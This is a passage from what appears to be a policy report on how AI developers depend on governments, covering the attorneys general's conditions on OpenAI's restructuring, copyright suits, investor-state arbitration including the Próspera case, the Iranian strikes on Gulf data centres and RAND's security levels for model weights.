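Company law gave two state officials more influence over a frontier AI developer than most national governments have. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to remove its profit-making business from the nonprofit's oversight.

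OpenAI could not easily have recapitalized without the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because either could have asked a court to stop it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

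Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. By her department's account, OpenAI abandoned its first plan after she and California's Rob Bonta pressed it to. Under the new plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept control of it. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, in exchange for conditions that included these:

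- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds continuing supervision. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. The company's senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit reimburses the cost of outside experts who review major transactions. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

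The attorneys general were in a strong position by all the tests in the previous section. OpenAI stood to lose a lot from delay, because SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The two states would have lost little by waiting. OpenAI also had no private substitute for their approval, and it could not simply move a charity's assets to a friendlier state.

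An ordinary company can leave a state much more easily. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a shareholder vote, and the threat of such moves limits what Delaware can demand from businesses in general. The two attorneys general have leverage over OpenAI because its founders chose to start it as a nonprofit. Anthropic has never been a charity, so neither attorney general has similar leverage over it.

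Critics disagree about what the conditions achieved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain notes that the original plan would have left a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, and compared with that plan the officials obtained a lot. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The terms partly support his view. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who don't also sit on the company's board, but the two boards can otherwise have the same members. The promise to stay in California also no longer applies if the directors decide that their legal duties require a move. The attorneys general secured a committee with the power to stop a dangerous release, but they cannot make it use that power. They can take OpenAI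 to court if it breaks the terms, and Jennings has said that her office is "not shy" about doing so.

### Copyright and liability claims against developers

The courts that protect a developer's secrets also hear claims against it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept. He then let the case proceed on behalf of a large class of copyright owners.

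Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed up to about $75 billion, more than sixteen times its 2025 revenue. Such a large award was unlikely, but even a small chance of it made settling sensible. The settlement was still about a third of that year's revenue, but Anthropic paid it to private claimants, and the government gained nothing for itself by providing the court.

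Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, ruled for Meta in a similar suit, but only because the authors who sued failed to produce evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He said training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. Earlier in 2025, a judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so developers need an appeals court or Congress for a rule they can rely on.

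A generous rule on training data may also help developers' competitors. If developers can train on other people's books without permission, it is harder for them to argue that a Chinese company may not train on their models' answers. Computer Weekly notes that the firms complaining about such distillation are themselves accused of taking other people's data.

Besides copyright claims, developers face claims that their products harmed users. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Lawsuits like this let citizens put pressure on a developer without any official deciding to act. A legislature can still affect all such lawsuits at once by limiting damages or defining reasonable care. Protection from liability is therefore one of the more valuable things a legislature could offer the industry.

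### Pre-emption as an offer

The United States government can also offer to override the laws of individual states, which lawyers call pre-emption. A developer would then follow one set of rules instead of as many as fifty. The Trump administration has wanted this since 2025, but Congress dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from that year's budget act. An executive order in December 2025 threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and called for a task force to sue them, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026. Its grounds for challenging state laws include the claim that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The new Super Intelligence Task Force has taken over the Justice Department group's staff and open cases.

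Only Congress can pass a general pre-emption law, so the executive is offering something it cannot deliver alone. It can sue a state, though a judge would have to agree, or it can recommend a bill, as the White House did in March 2026.

These state laws are also fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that those that became law largely matched what developers already did. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The law he signed a year later mainly requires them to publish their safety precautions. New York dropped compulsory outside evaluations after fierce opposition, although Illinois has since approved a bill that includes them. Developers have won much of what they wanted from the states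 without federal help. Pre-emption would mainly help them by blocking stricter laws in future, and would help more if it also covered liability claims.

### Why courts make a poor threat

Developers would lose a great deal without courts, but a government can hardly use that dependence in a negotiation. Courts are open to everyone, and the Constitution protects access to them. A president who told judges to reject a critic's lawsuits would be acting unlawfully, and the judges would have every reason to ignore him. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the federal government depended on this judicial independence. If the state closed the courts to all companies, it would lose far more than it could gain from any one of them. Private arbitration adds little to a developer's bargaining power, since the state cannot credibly threaten to take away the courts that arbitration would replace.

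Prosecution is easier to withhold. Prosecutors have wide discretion, and the victim of a crime cannot force them to bring charges. An attorney general could quietly give low priority to thefts from a company the president dislikes. But if the stolen weights were going to China, the United States would suffer too, which weakens the threat. Investigating the company itself is a better threat, because it takes little government effort and can worry investors and customers for months, even if it ends without charges.

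The administration's campaign against law firms in 2025 is the nearest test of such pressure. President Trump issued executive orders against several firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders threatened the firms' lawyers with loss of security clearances and access to federal buildings, and their clients with loss of government contracts. Four firms sued, and federal judges blocked the orders against all four. Nine others made deals with the White House, together promising about $940 million in free legal work. The firms that made deals could have used much the same legal arguments as those that won, but many feared that their clients would leave before a court could rule.

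## Private arbitration and claims against host states

Many of the law firms that gave in to the White House in 2025 did so because going to court would have taken too long. Companies that cannot wait for a court, or don't trust the court that would hear their case, often agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitrators. In a dispute between two companies, arbitration replaces most of a trial. It affects a state's bargaining power more directly when a company has a dispute with a foreign government, because the company can claim compensation without going through that government's courts.

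### From contract to payment

Suppose a California developer pays a British cloud company $2 billion in advance for computing power that never arrives. Their contract has an arbitration clause that names an institution to run the case and makes Singapore the seat. The seat is the place whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts supervise it, wherever the hearings happen.

The developer may need a court before the arbitration starts. If the cloud company sues in London instead, the developer must ask the English judge to halt that lawsuit. The judge will normally agree, because Britain belongs to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitration with more than 170 members. Each side then picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. If the cloud company refuses to take part, the arbitral institution picks for it and the case goes on. If the cloud company starts moving its money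 out of reach, or a former employee refuses to testify, only a court can force the bank to freeze the account or the witness to appear.

The arbitrators' decision, called an award, is usually final, but the loser can ask a court at the seat of the arbitration to set it aside for reasons such as bias, fraud or lack of jurisdiction. In 2023 a London judge set aside an award against Nigeria that had grown with interest to about $11 billion, after finding that the company had won it using bribery and false evidence.

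If the cloud company loses and refuses to pay, the developer can take the award to a court wherever the company has assets. The Convention obliges that court to enforce the award, though Quinn Emanuel lists a few exceptions. The court may refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if the loser had no proper notice, if the tribunal was wrongly composed or if another court has set the award aside. It may also refuse if local law doesn't allow arbitrators to decide that kind of dispute, or if the award conflicts with local public policy. The court does not check whether the arbitrators got the facts right.

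Arbitration is most useful to a developer in countries that rarely enforce American judgments. China has belonged to the New York Convention since 1987, so an arbitral award can help a developer reach a Chinese customer's assets, which an American judgment rarely does. Arbitration would be less useful against the companies accused of copying Claude, because Anthropic would first have to show that whoever was behind the fake accounts had agreed to arbitrate.

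### What arbitrators cannot decide

Arbitrators can bind only the parties that agreed to use them. Google could not have sent the criminal case against Linwei Ding to arbitration, because only the government can prosecute a crime. Most regulatory duties cannot be arbitrated either. A developer and a chip supplier can arbitrate over who bears the loss when the government refuses an export licence, but the arbitrators cannot grant the licence.

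Private claims under regulatory laws are a partial exception. The Supreme Court let arbitrators hear a competition-law claim in *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985). But in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), it ruled that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer.

People who never signed a contract with the developer can also go to court, as writers did when they sued Anthropic over pirated books, and as a data centre's neighbours could. Their claims may be among the largest a developer faces, and no clause in the developer's contracts can keep those claims from a jury.

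### Trade that relies on reputation

Some merchants have needed very little help from courts. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club promise to bring their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who keep their decisions secret as long as the loser pays. Otherwise, the club publicises the default, including to diamond exchanges abroad, and other dealers stop trading with that person. In a 2001 study, Bernstein found a similar system among American cotton merchants, whose associations write the trade's rules, arbitrate quickly and expel members who ignore an award.

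The economist Avner Greif found a much older example in the letters of eleventh-century Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders, who had to trust agents in distant ports with their goods. By Greif's account, the merchants shared news about these agents and refused to hire any who had cheated another member of the group. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Edward Stringham gives the further example of the early stock markets in seventeenth-century Amsterdam and eighteenth-century London. The authorities refused to enforce most share contracts, but brokers traded anyway, and those in London wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard.

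Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the evidence on the Maghribi traders in 2012 and concluded that the traders also used courts and that the letters don't show the collective boycott Greif described. Greif has defended his reading. In *Stateless Commerce* (2017), Barak Richman attributes much of the diamond dealers' honesty to family and religious ties, which an industry club cannot create. New York courts will also enforce the dealers' club's arbitration awards. A reply to Stringham in the same issue of Cato Unbound points out that most of his cases don't raise the issue of physical force. The issue does arise for data centres, because someone has to remove a tenant who won't leave.

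Reputation seems to deter cheating when the same firms deal with each other repeatedly, all of them hear about any cheating, and a cheat loses more from being excluded than it gains. Suppose a firm would gain G by breaking a contract, and its reputation earns it v a year. At a discount rate of r, that reputation is worth v/r today, so the firm will keep the contract only if v/r is greater than G. For example, a hypothetical diamond dealer whose reputation earns $300,000 a year, discounted at 10%, has $3 million to lose, and would lose money overall by stealing stones worth $500,000.

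Chip, cloud and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly. Several of Anthropic's suppliers own shares in it, which gives them a reason to treat it well. But contracts between companies in the industry are largely confidential, so news of cheating may not spread. Excluding a company that cheats is even harder to organise. Nvidia would lose a great deal of revenue if it stopped selling chips to Microsoft for cheating another company, and competition law forbids many agreements among rivals to boycott a company.

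The contracts are also too large for reputation alone to enforce. At the same 10% discount rate, a reputation that earns a cloud company $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion, so the company would still gain if abandoning an order saved it $20 billion. Its customers can reduce the temptation to default by paying in stages or by demanding deposits, as futures exchanges do. Companies probably settle most disputes over late deliveries to protect their reputations, but the lawsuits between OpenAI and Apple suggest that technology companies still want a court to decide when the stakes are high.

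### AI arbitrators

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) announced that an AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration institution had previously used AI to generate awards. The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, and both parties have to opt in. The tool summarises their submissions and drafts the reasoning. The parties check the summaries, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and can revise it before issuing the award. KJK (2026) notes that the tool was still limited to a narrow set of cases at the end of May 2026. Quinn Emanuel considers wide use uncertain and suggests that companies may write contracts that require a human to decide.

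A dispute over a $2 billion computing contract would probably depend on which engineers' testimony to believe, so a documents-only process wouldn't suit it. The loser might also resist payment by arguing that it never agreed to the procedure, which is a ground for refusing enforcement under the New York Convention. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has forecast that AI will help private courts spread, but even a cheap, instant award is worth little until someone can seize the loser's assets.

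### Claims against a host state

A commercial arbitration clause binds a government only if the government has signed it, but in most investment treaties each state agrees in advance to arbitrate with investors from the other (investor-state arbitration). Quinn Emanuel cites a count of at least 2,608 investment treaties in force. Many of the cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. These treaties provide the main legal remedy for hold-up by a foreign state.

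Investors usually bring one of two claims. A claim of expropriation covers both outright seizure and indirect measures that destroy an investment's value, such as cancelling a permit the investment needs to operate. A claim for breach of "fair and equitable treatment" covers arbitrary or discriminatory conduct and broken promises that the investor relied on. In either case, the tribunal normally awards money rather than ordering the state to restore a cancelled permit.

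Quinn Emanuel's briefing, labelled as attorney advertising, applies cases from mining and energy to data centres. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that allowed a Canadian company, Bear Creek, to develop a silver mine. A tribunal ruled this an indirect expropriation, but it awarded Bear Creek only about $18 million of the more than $500 million it had claimed, because the mine was unbuilt and its future profits were speculative. A developer that loses a permit before construction might likewise recover what it has spent and little else.

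Ontario suspended offshore wind development even though it had signed a contract with Windstream, an American-owned company. Canada had to pay C$25.2 million, partly because Ontario had done little to study the scientific uncertainty it gave as its reason and had left the company's position unresolved. By contrast, the Irish regulator's 2021 halt to new data-centre connections around Dublin applied to the whole industry, so a claim over the halt would have been weaker.

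An investor can strengthen its position with a stabilisation clause, in which the state promises to exempt the project from later changes in the law or cover their cost. Spain's experience shows why a specific promise matters. Spain guaranteed renewable-energy producers a fixed price for the life of their plants, attracted an estimated €13 billion from abroad, and then cut the payments retroactively after the financial crisis. More than fifty claims followed, and investors had won a substantial majority of those decided by the time Quinn Emanuel wrote. Investors who could point to an assurance about their own plant or tariff did better than those who had relied only on the general law. A developer therefore has reason to want its power price in a signed agreement that names the site.

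States have defences too. Tribunals often accept regulation that serves a real public purpose and treats foreign and domestic companies alike, even when it is expensive for investors. Many treaties also have a security exception, and some let the state judge what its security requires. Sweden excluded Huawei's equipment from 5G networks on security grounds, and Huawei's case against it, pending since 2022, may show how far a tribunal will question such a judgment. Governments increasingly describe AI and data centres as matters of national security, so this defence could become common.

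Most of Quinn Emanuel's examples are investor victories, but the UN trade body UNCTAD has counted more decisions for states than awards to investors across all concluded treaty cases.

Even an uncertain claim affects a negotiation. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $30 billion without a grid connection and the state would lose $4 billion, so the developer conceded $13 billion. If the state had promised the connection in writing, the developer might also have a treaty claim. Suppose both sides value that claim at $6 billion on average, after allowing for the chance that it fails. Without a deal, the developer would then lose $24 billion and the state $10 billion, so the concession falls to (24 − 10) / 2 = $7 billion. The claim reduces the concession by its full value because the state would pay it, which raises the state's loss as well as lowering the developer's. A substitute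 such as gas turbines lowers only the developer's loss, so it reduces the concession by half of what it saves the developer. The developer can also keep negotiating while the case runs. Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, claimed €4.3 billion from Germany for the early closure of two nuclear plants and settled for €1.425 billion.

### Próspera and Honduras

The dispute between Honduras and Próspera, a privately run city on the island of Roatán, is an unusually clear test of these rules. A 2013 Honduran law allowed special zones, known as ZEDEs, to have their own regulations, taxes and courts. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., set one up. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. The judges also made the ruling retroactive by eight votes to seven, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera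 busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

The company and two affiliates, one of which is the private arbitration provider Próspera Arbitration Center LLC, took Honduras to ICSID. The investors first claimed about $10.8 billion, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still used that figure in April. By then the investors had cut the claim to $1.63 billion in their main written argument, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). The smaller sum is about 4% of Honduras's annual GDP.

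Erick Brimen, Próspera's chief executive, told La Prensa that Honduras had guaranteed the zone's rights for at least fifty years (*El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*). He cites an agreement with Kuwait and says its terms extend to American investors through CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos responds that the court was entitled to rule retroactively, that nobody has taken the company's property, and that Próspera could carry on under ordinary law. He accepts that investors have grounds for a claim because the zone law was in force when they invested, but says they would have to prove their losses.

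Honduras argues that its essential security interests put the whole case beyond the tribunal's jurisdiction, and that Próspera never complied with the zone law. Honduras asked the tribunal to decide these and other objections before the main dispute. The tribunal refused in March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), because the objections overlapped with the main dispute or would not end the whole case. It also provisionally doubted that the security argument concerned jurisdiction. After more than three years, the tribunal has not decided whether Honduras broke its obligations.

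Honduras also found that leaving ICSID did not end the claims against it. The previous government withdrew in August 2024, but La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) reports that existing cases continued and investors filed a new one after the withdrawal. Honduras's renewed membership took effect on 16 August 2026 (La Prensa, 2026; Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026). It had fourteen cases pending at the time. President Nasry Asfura's government hopes that membership will attract investment, while IISD notes that critics fear more claims that a poor country cannot afford.

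The company now wants talks and has promised to attract more than $1 billion of investment if Honduras lets it operate. The state's attorney general for civil matters, Dagoberto Aspra, says he is open to conciliation but must obey the Supreme Court. The pending claim probably helps the company, though the change of government may matter more. The tribunal can award the company money, but it cannot acquit anyone or take away the state's power to prosecute. On 21 September 2026, Aspra's office filed a criminal complaint accusing two people linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The company is not a party to that case.

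### Collecting from a state

States usually pay the awards made against them. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards up to the end of 2021, which found that states complied voluntarily or settled in about 90% of the damages cases with a known outcome. Compliance may be lower in the cases with unknown outcomes. States that want new investment have a strong reason to pay, but some still don't. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, with at least $1.3 billion outstanding.

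If a state refuses to pay an award, the investor has to turn to national courts. Courts in ICSID's member states must treat an ICSID award as they would a final domestic judgment, and may check only that it is authentic. They can refuse to enforce other awards on the grounds listed in the New York Convention. In both cases, sovereign immunity generally protects property that a state uses for official purposes, such as an embassy, so the investor has to find commercial assets in a country whose courts will allow their seizure. The German businessman Franz Sedelmayer spent more than a decade pursuing Russian property and recovered only part of his award.

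A company's choice of where to enforce an award can bring another government into the dispute. Courts in the European Union have ruled against treaty claims by investors from one member state against another, so companies with awards against Spain have tried to enforce them in Australia, Britain and the United States. The mining company Crystallex won $1.2 billion from Venezuela in 2016 and sought to collect it through a Delaware court by forcing the sale of Citgo, a Venezuelan-owned oil refiner. The judge approved a buyer in November 2025, but the sale still needed a licence from the US Treasury.

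Arbitration prevents a host state from judging its own case and makes it expensive for the state to break a specific promise. But the power to enforce payment then lies with the states where its assets are held. An American developer with an award against a Gulf monarchy might well look for assets in New York, where good relations with Washington would help the developer.

### Why treaties don't help American developers at home

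Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no treaty claim against the United States government. Either could try to acquire one by putting a foreign holding company above its American business. Some tribunals have accepted such structures. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004), the tribunal let a Lithuanian company sue Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it.

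Many US treaties let the United States deny protection to a foreign company that Americans own or control, if the company has no substantial business in its supposed home country. A claim can also fail if the company restructured after the dispute became foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong affiliate before suing Australia over plain cigarette packaging, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse for this reason. A developer that restructured after falling out with the White House would probably lose on the same ground.

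Structuring an investment to gain treaty protection is more useful abroad. In late 2025 Microsoft announced large data-centre investments in the United Arab Emirates, xAI in Saudi Arabia and Google in India, and the United States had no investment treaty in force with any of the three countries. A company could instead invest through an affiliate in a country that has a treaty with the host state, provided that the affiliate is a real business and the company sets it up before a dispute arises.

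Foreign shareholders in an American developer might have claims of their own. Singapore's state investment fund GIC owns shares in Anthropic, for example, and Singapore's trade agreement with the United States protects investors. But the American government has long argued that minority shareholders cannot claim for losses suffered by the company. The agreement also exempts any measures the United States considers necessary for security, and by 2025 the United States had never lost an investor-state case.

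## Protection from armed attack, sabotage and espionage

Arbitrators can make a state compensate a developer for cancelling a permit, but they can't protect a data centre from a drone attack. A data centre is a large, fixed target full of expensive equipment, and foreign governments have as much reason as criminals to want the files inside it. The protection a developer needs from the state depends on who is attacking.

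| Threat | What a company can do itself | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass and ordinary crime | Fences, cameras, guards | Search warrants, prosecution, prison |
| Organised sabotage | Armed guards, spare equipment, copies of data elsewhere | Watching the group before it acts, armed police |
| Espionage by foreign intelligence services | Limits on access, consensual staff checks, monitoring of its own networks | Secret intelligence, security clearances, retaliation |
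| Military attack | Thick concrete, distance, backups abroad | Air defence, retaliation |

### What guards and security teams may do

In most of the United States, private guards have few powers beyond those of other citizens. They can order a trespasser to leave, use reasonable force if the trespasser refuses, and in many states hold someone caught committing a serious crime until the police arrive. Deadly force is generally lawful only against a threat of death or serious injury. A guard therefore can't normally shoot someone for wrecking a transformer, though a few states, such as Texas, give people more latitude to defend property.

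These powers are adequate against thieves but less so against an organised group. Guards encounter saboteurs only at the fence, while police and intelligence services can tap phones and recruit informants months earlier.

A company also can't lawfully shoot down a drone. American law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one is a federal crime. Jamming a drone's radio signals is a federal crime too. Congress has given exceptions to a few federal agencies and, since December 2025, to trained state and local police, but not to the owners of the sites that drones fly over.

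Similar limits apply to computer security. A developer's security team can block intruders and trace their activity on the company's own systems, but it can't legally break into the thief's server to delete stolen model weights, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes no exception for victims. A 2019 bill to create one never passed.

### Guards at nuclear plants

A state can extend these private powers if it also supervises them, as the United States does at commercial nuclear power plants. The guards there work for the plant's owner or a contractor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, tells owners what kind of attack their guards must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years. Owners must also send the FBI the fingerprints of anyone who will have unescorted access to the plant, so that it can check for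 a criminal record.

A 2005 law allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorise guards at nuclear sites to carry weapons that state law would otherwise forbid, including machine guns. The rules on when these guards may shoot remain close to those for other guards. They may use deadly force to defend themselves or others, and otherwise only where state law permits it.

Even these guards don't have to be ready for a war, because a federal rule from 1967 exempts a plant's owner from protecting it against attack by "an enemy of the United States". The question had come up over a planned plant in Florida, within easy reach of Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968, leaving that kind of defence to the government.

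In Britain, an armed state police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, guards civil nuclear sites, and the operators pay most of the cost. A government could protect data centres the same way, controlling the guards and charging the developers for them.

Under an American-style licence, a data centre's guards would get better weapons and access to FBI records, but the owner would have to let the government inspect the site and decide what security is adequate. Nuclear companies accept this because they can't operate a plant without a licence. Data centres need no equivalent federal licence, so their owners can refuse these terms.

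### The Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Banking and payments failed (Kahn 2026, in Fortune), as did ride-sharing and food-delivery apps.

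AWS divides each region into several zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline at once. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which shut down the whole region. Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but the region had already been offline for months.

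On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). More than six months after the first strike, it was still working on the other two Emirati zones, and it said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions. AWS had been advising those in Bahrain to do so since March, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

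Both countries' armed forces and the American units based there were responsible for air defence. Press accounts of the strikes mention no defences at the data centres themselves. The emergency response also came from the state. After a strike at the start of April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry sent civil defence teams to fight a fire at a company's premises. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* identifies the company as Amazon.

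AWS rents computing to AI developers, but Iran also threatened a data centre built for a developer. The Asia Society reports that on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and accused them of supporting American intelligence, communications and AI. On 3 April a Guard officer threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data-centre project in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Oracle. In its video, the Guard promised "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, recorded no attack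 on the site as of 6 April. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in the UAE on 2 April, but the Emirati government denied it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

Under the laws of war, a data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American armed forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though they haven't disclosed whether the strikes affected them. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that AI facilities are likely targets in a war because American and allied commanders increasingly depend on them. If so, selling to the armed forces increases a developer's need for their protection. The Stargate site is close to Al Dhafra Air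 Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, so the forces that help defend the area also draw attacks to it.

### What changed in the Gulf afterwards

The Emirati government began to redesign the planned five-gigawatt campus of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. The campus was originally meant to occupy a single 26-square-kilometre site. Six people familiar with the plans described the review to Reuters, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete.

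G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". But OpenAI had not signed a lease for the one-fifth of the campus it was expected to take, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. There may be other reasons for the delay, but a developer that hasn't signed can wait to see what protection the host will provide. Once it has installed its chips, it has to rely on whatever protection is there.

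Private precautions helped in this war. Customers with copies of their data in another country could restart their services there, and a developer can protect its model weights from destruction in the same way. However, backups don't replace lost computing power, and insurance policies commonly exclude war. Dispersing facilities and reinforcing them with concrete makes each attack less damaging, but it is expensive and doesn't remove the need for missile defense.

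### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

A spy who copies model weights leaves the building and the chips intact, so the developer may not know that anything has happened. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) set out what it would take to prevent this, after interviewing 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and government. The report created a scale that much of the industry now uses, with five security levels (SLs) based on the strongest attacker a system could probably resist:

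- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional criminals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** organised crime groups and disloyal employees
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state intelligence services
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those services

A company can buy much of what it needs for the lower levels, but SL5 is harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections, two people to approve critical operations, and buildings modelled on those in which American agencies handle secret intelligence. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding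 to do so.

The draft avoids relying on the state where possible. For example, the company's head of security would approve the buildings. The draft also sorts staff into five tiers with increasingly thorough background checks, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government security clearances. They leave open whether this is enough, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

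The law is part of the reason developers struggle to vet their staff. American employers can't search intelligence files, and federal law bars most of them from giving lie-detector tests. They also generally can't reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law or government contract requires it. If the state made vetting compulsory, it would give developers legal cover as well as information. Vetting also protects research methods, not just model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to these methods, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation.

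RAND's 2024 report deliberately covered only what developers could do for themselves. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts what governments, companies and others should do. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the most important step, ahead of better sharing of threat intelligence. The paper also recommends public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that refined and scored the options, and several authors disclose that they work for security companies, which could gain from the recommendations. Even so, deterrence is a job for states, since a developer can't threaten a foreign government with sanctions or retaliation.

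Developers have so far promised less than SL5. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most insiders, and explicitly excluded attacks by any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets the company. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't commit either company to it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre to share warnings about threats and for standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also lead author on RAND's original report, proposes going much further, with a national programme to bring American AI up to SL5.

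### Why a threat to withdraw protection is weak

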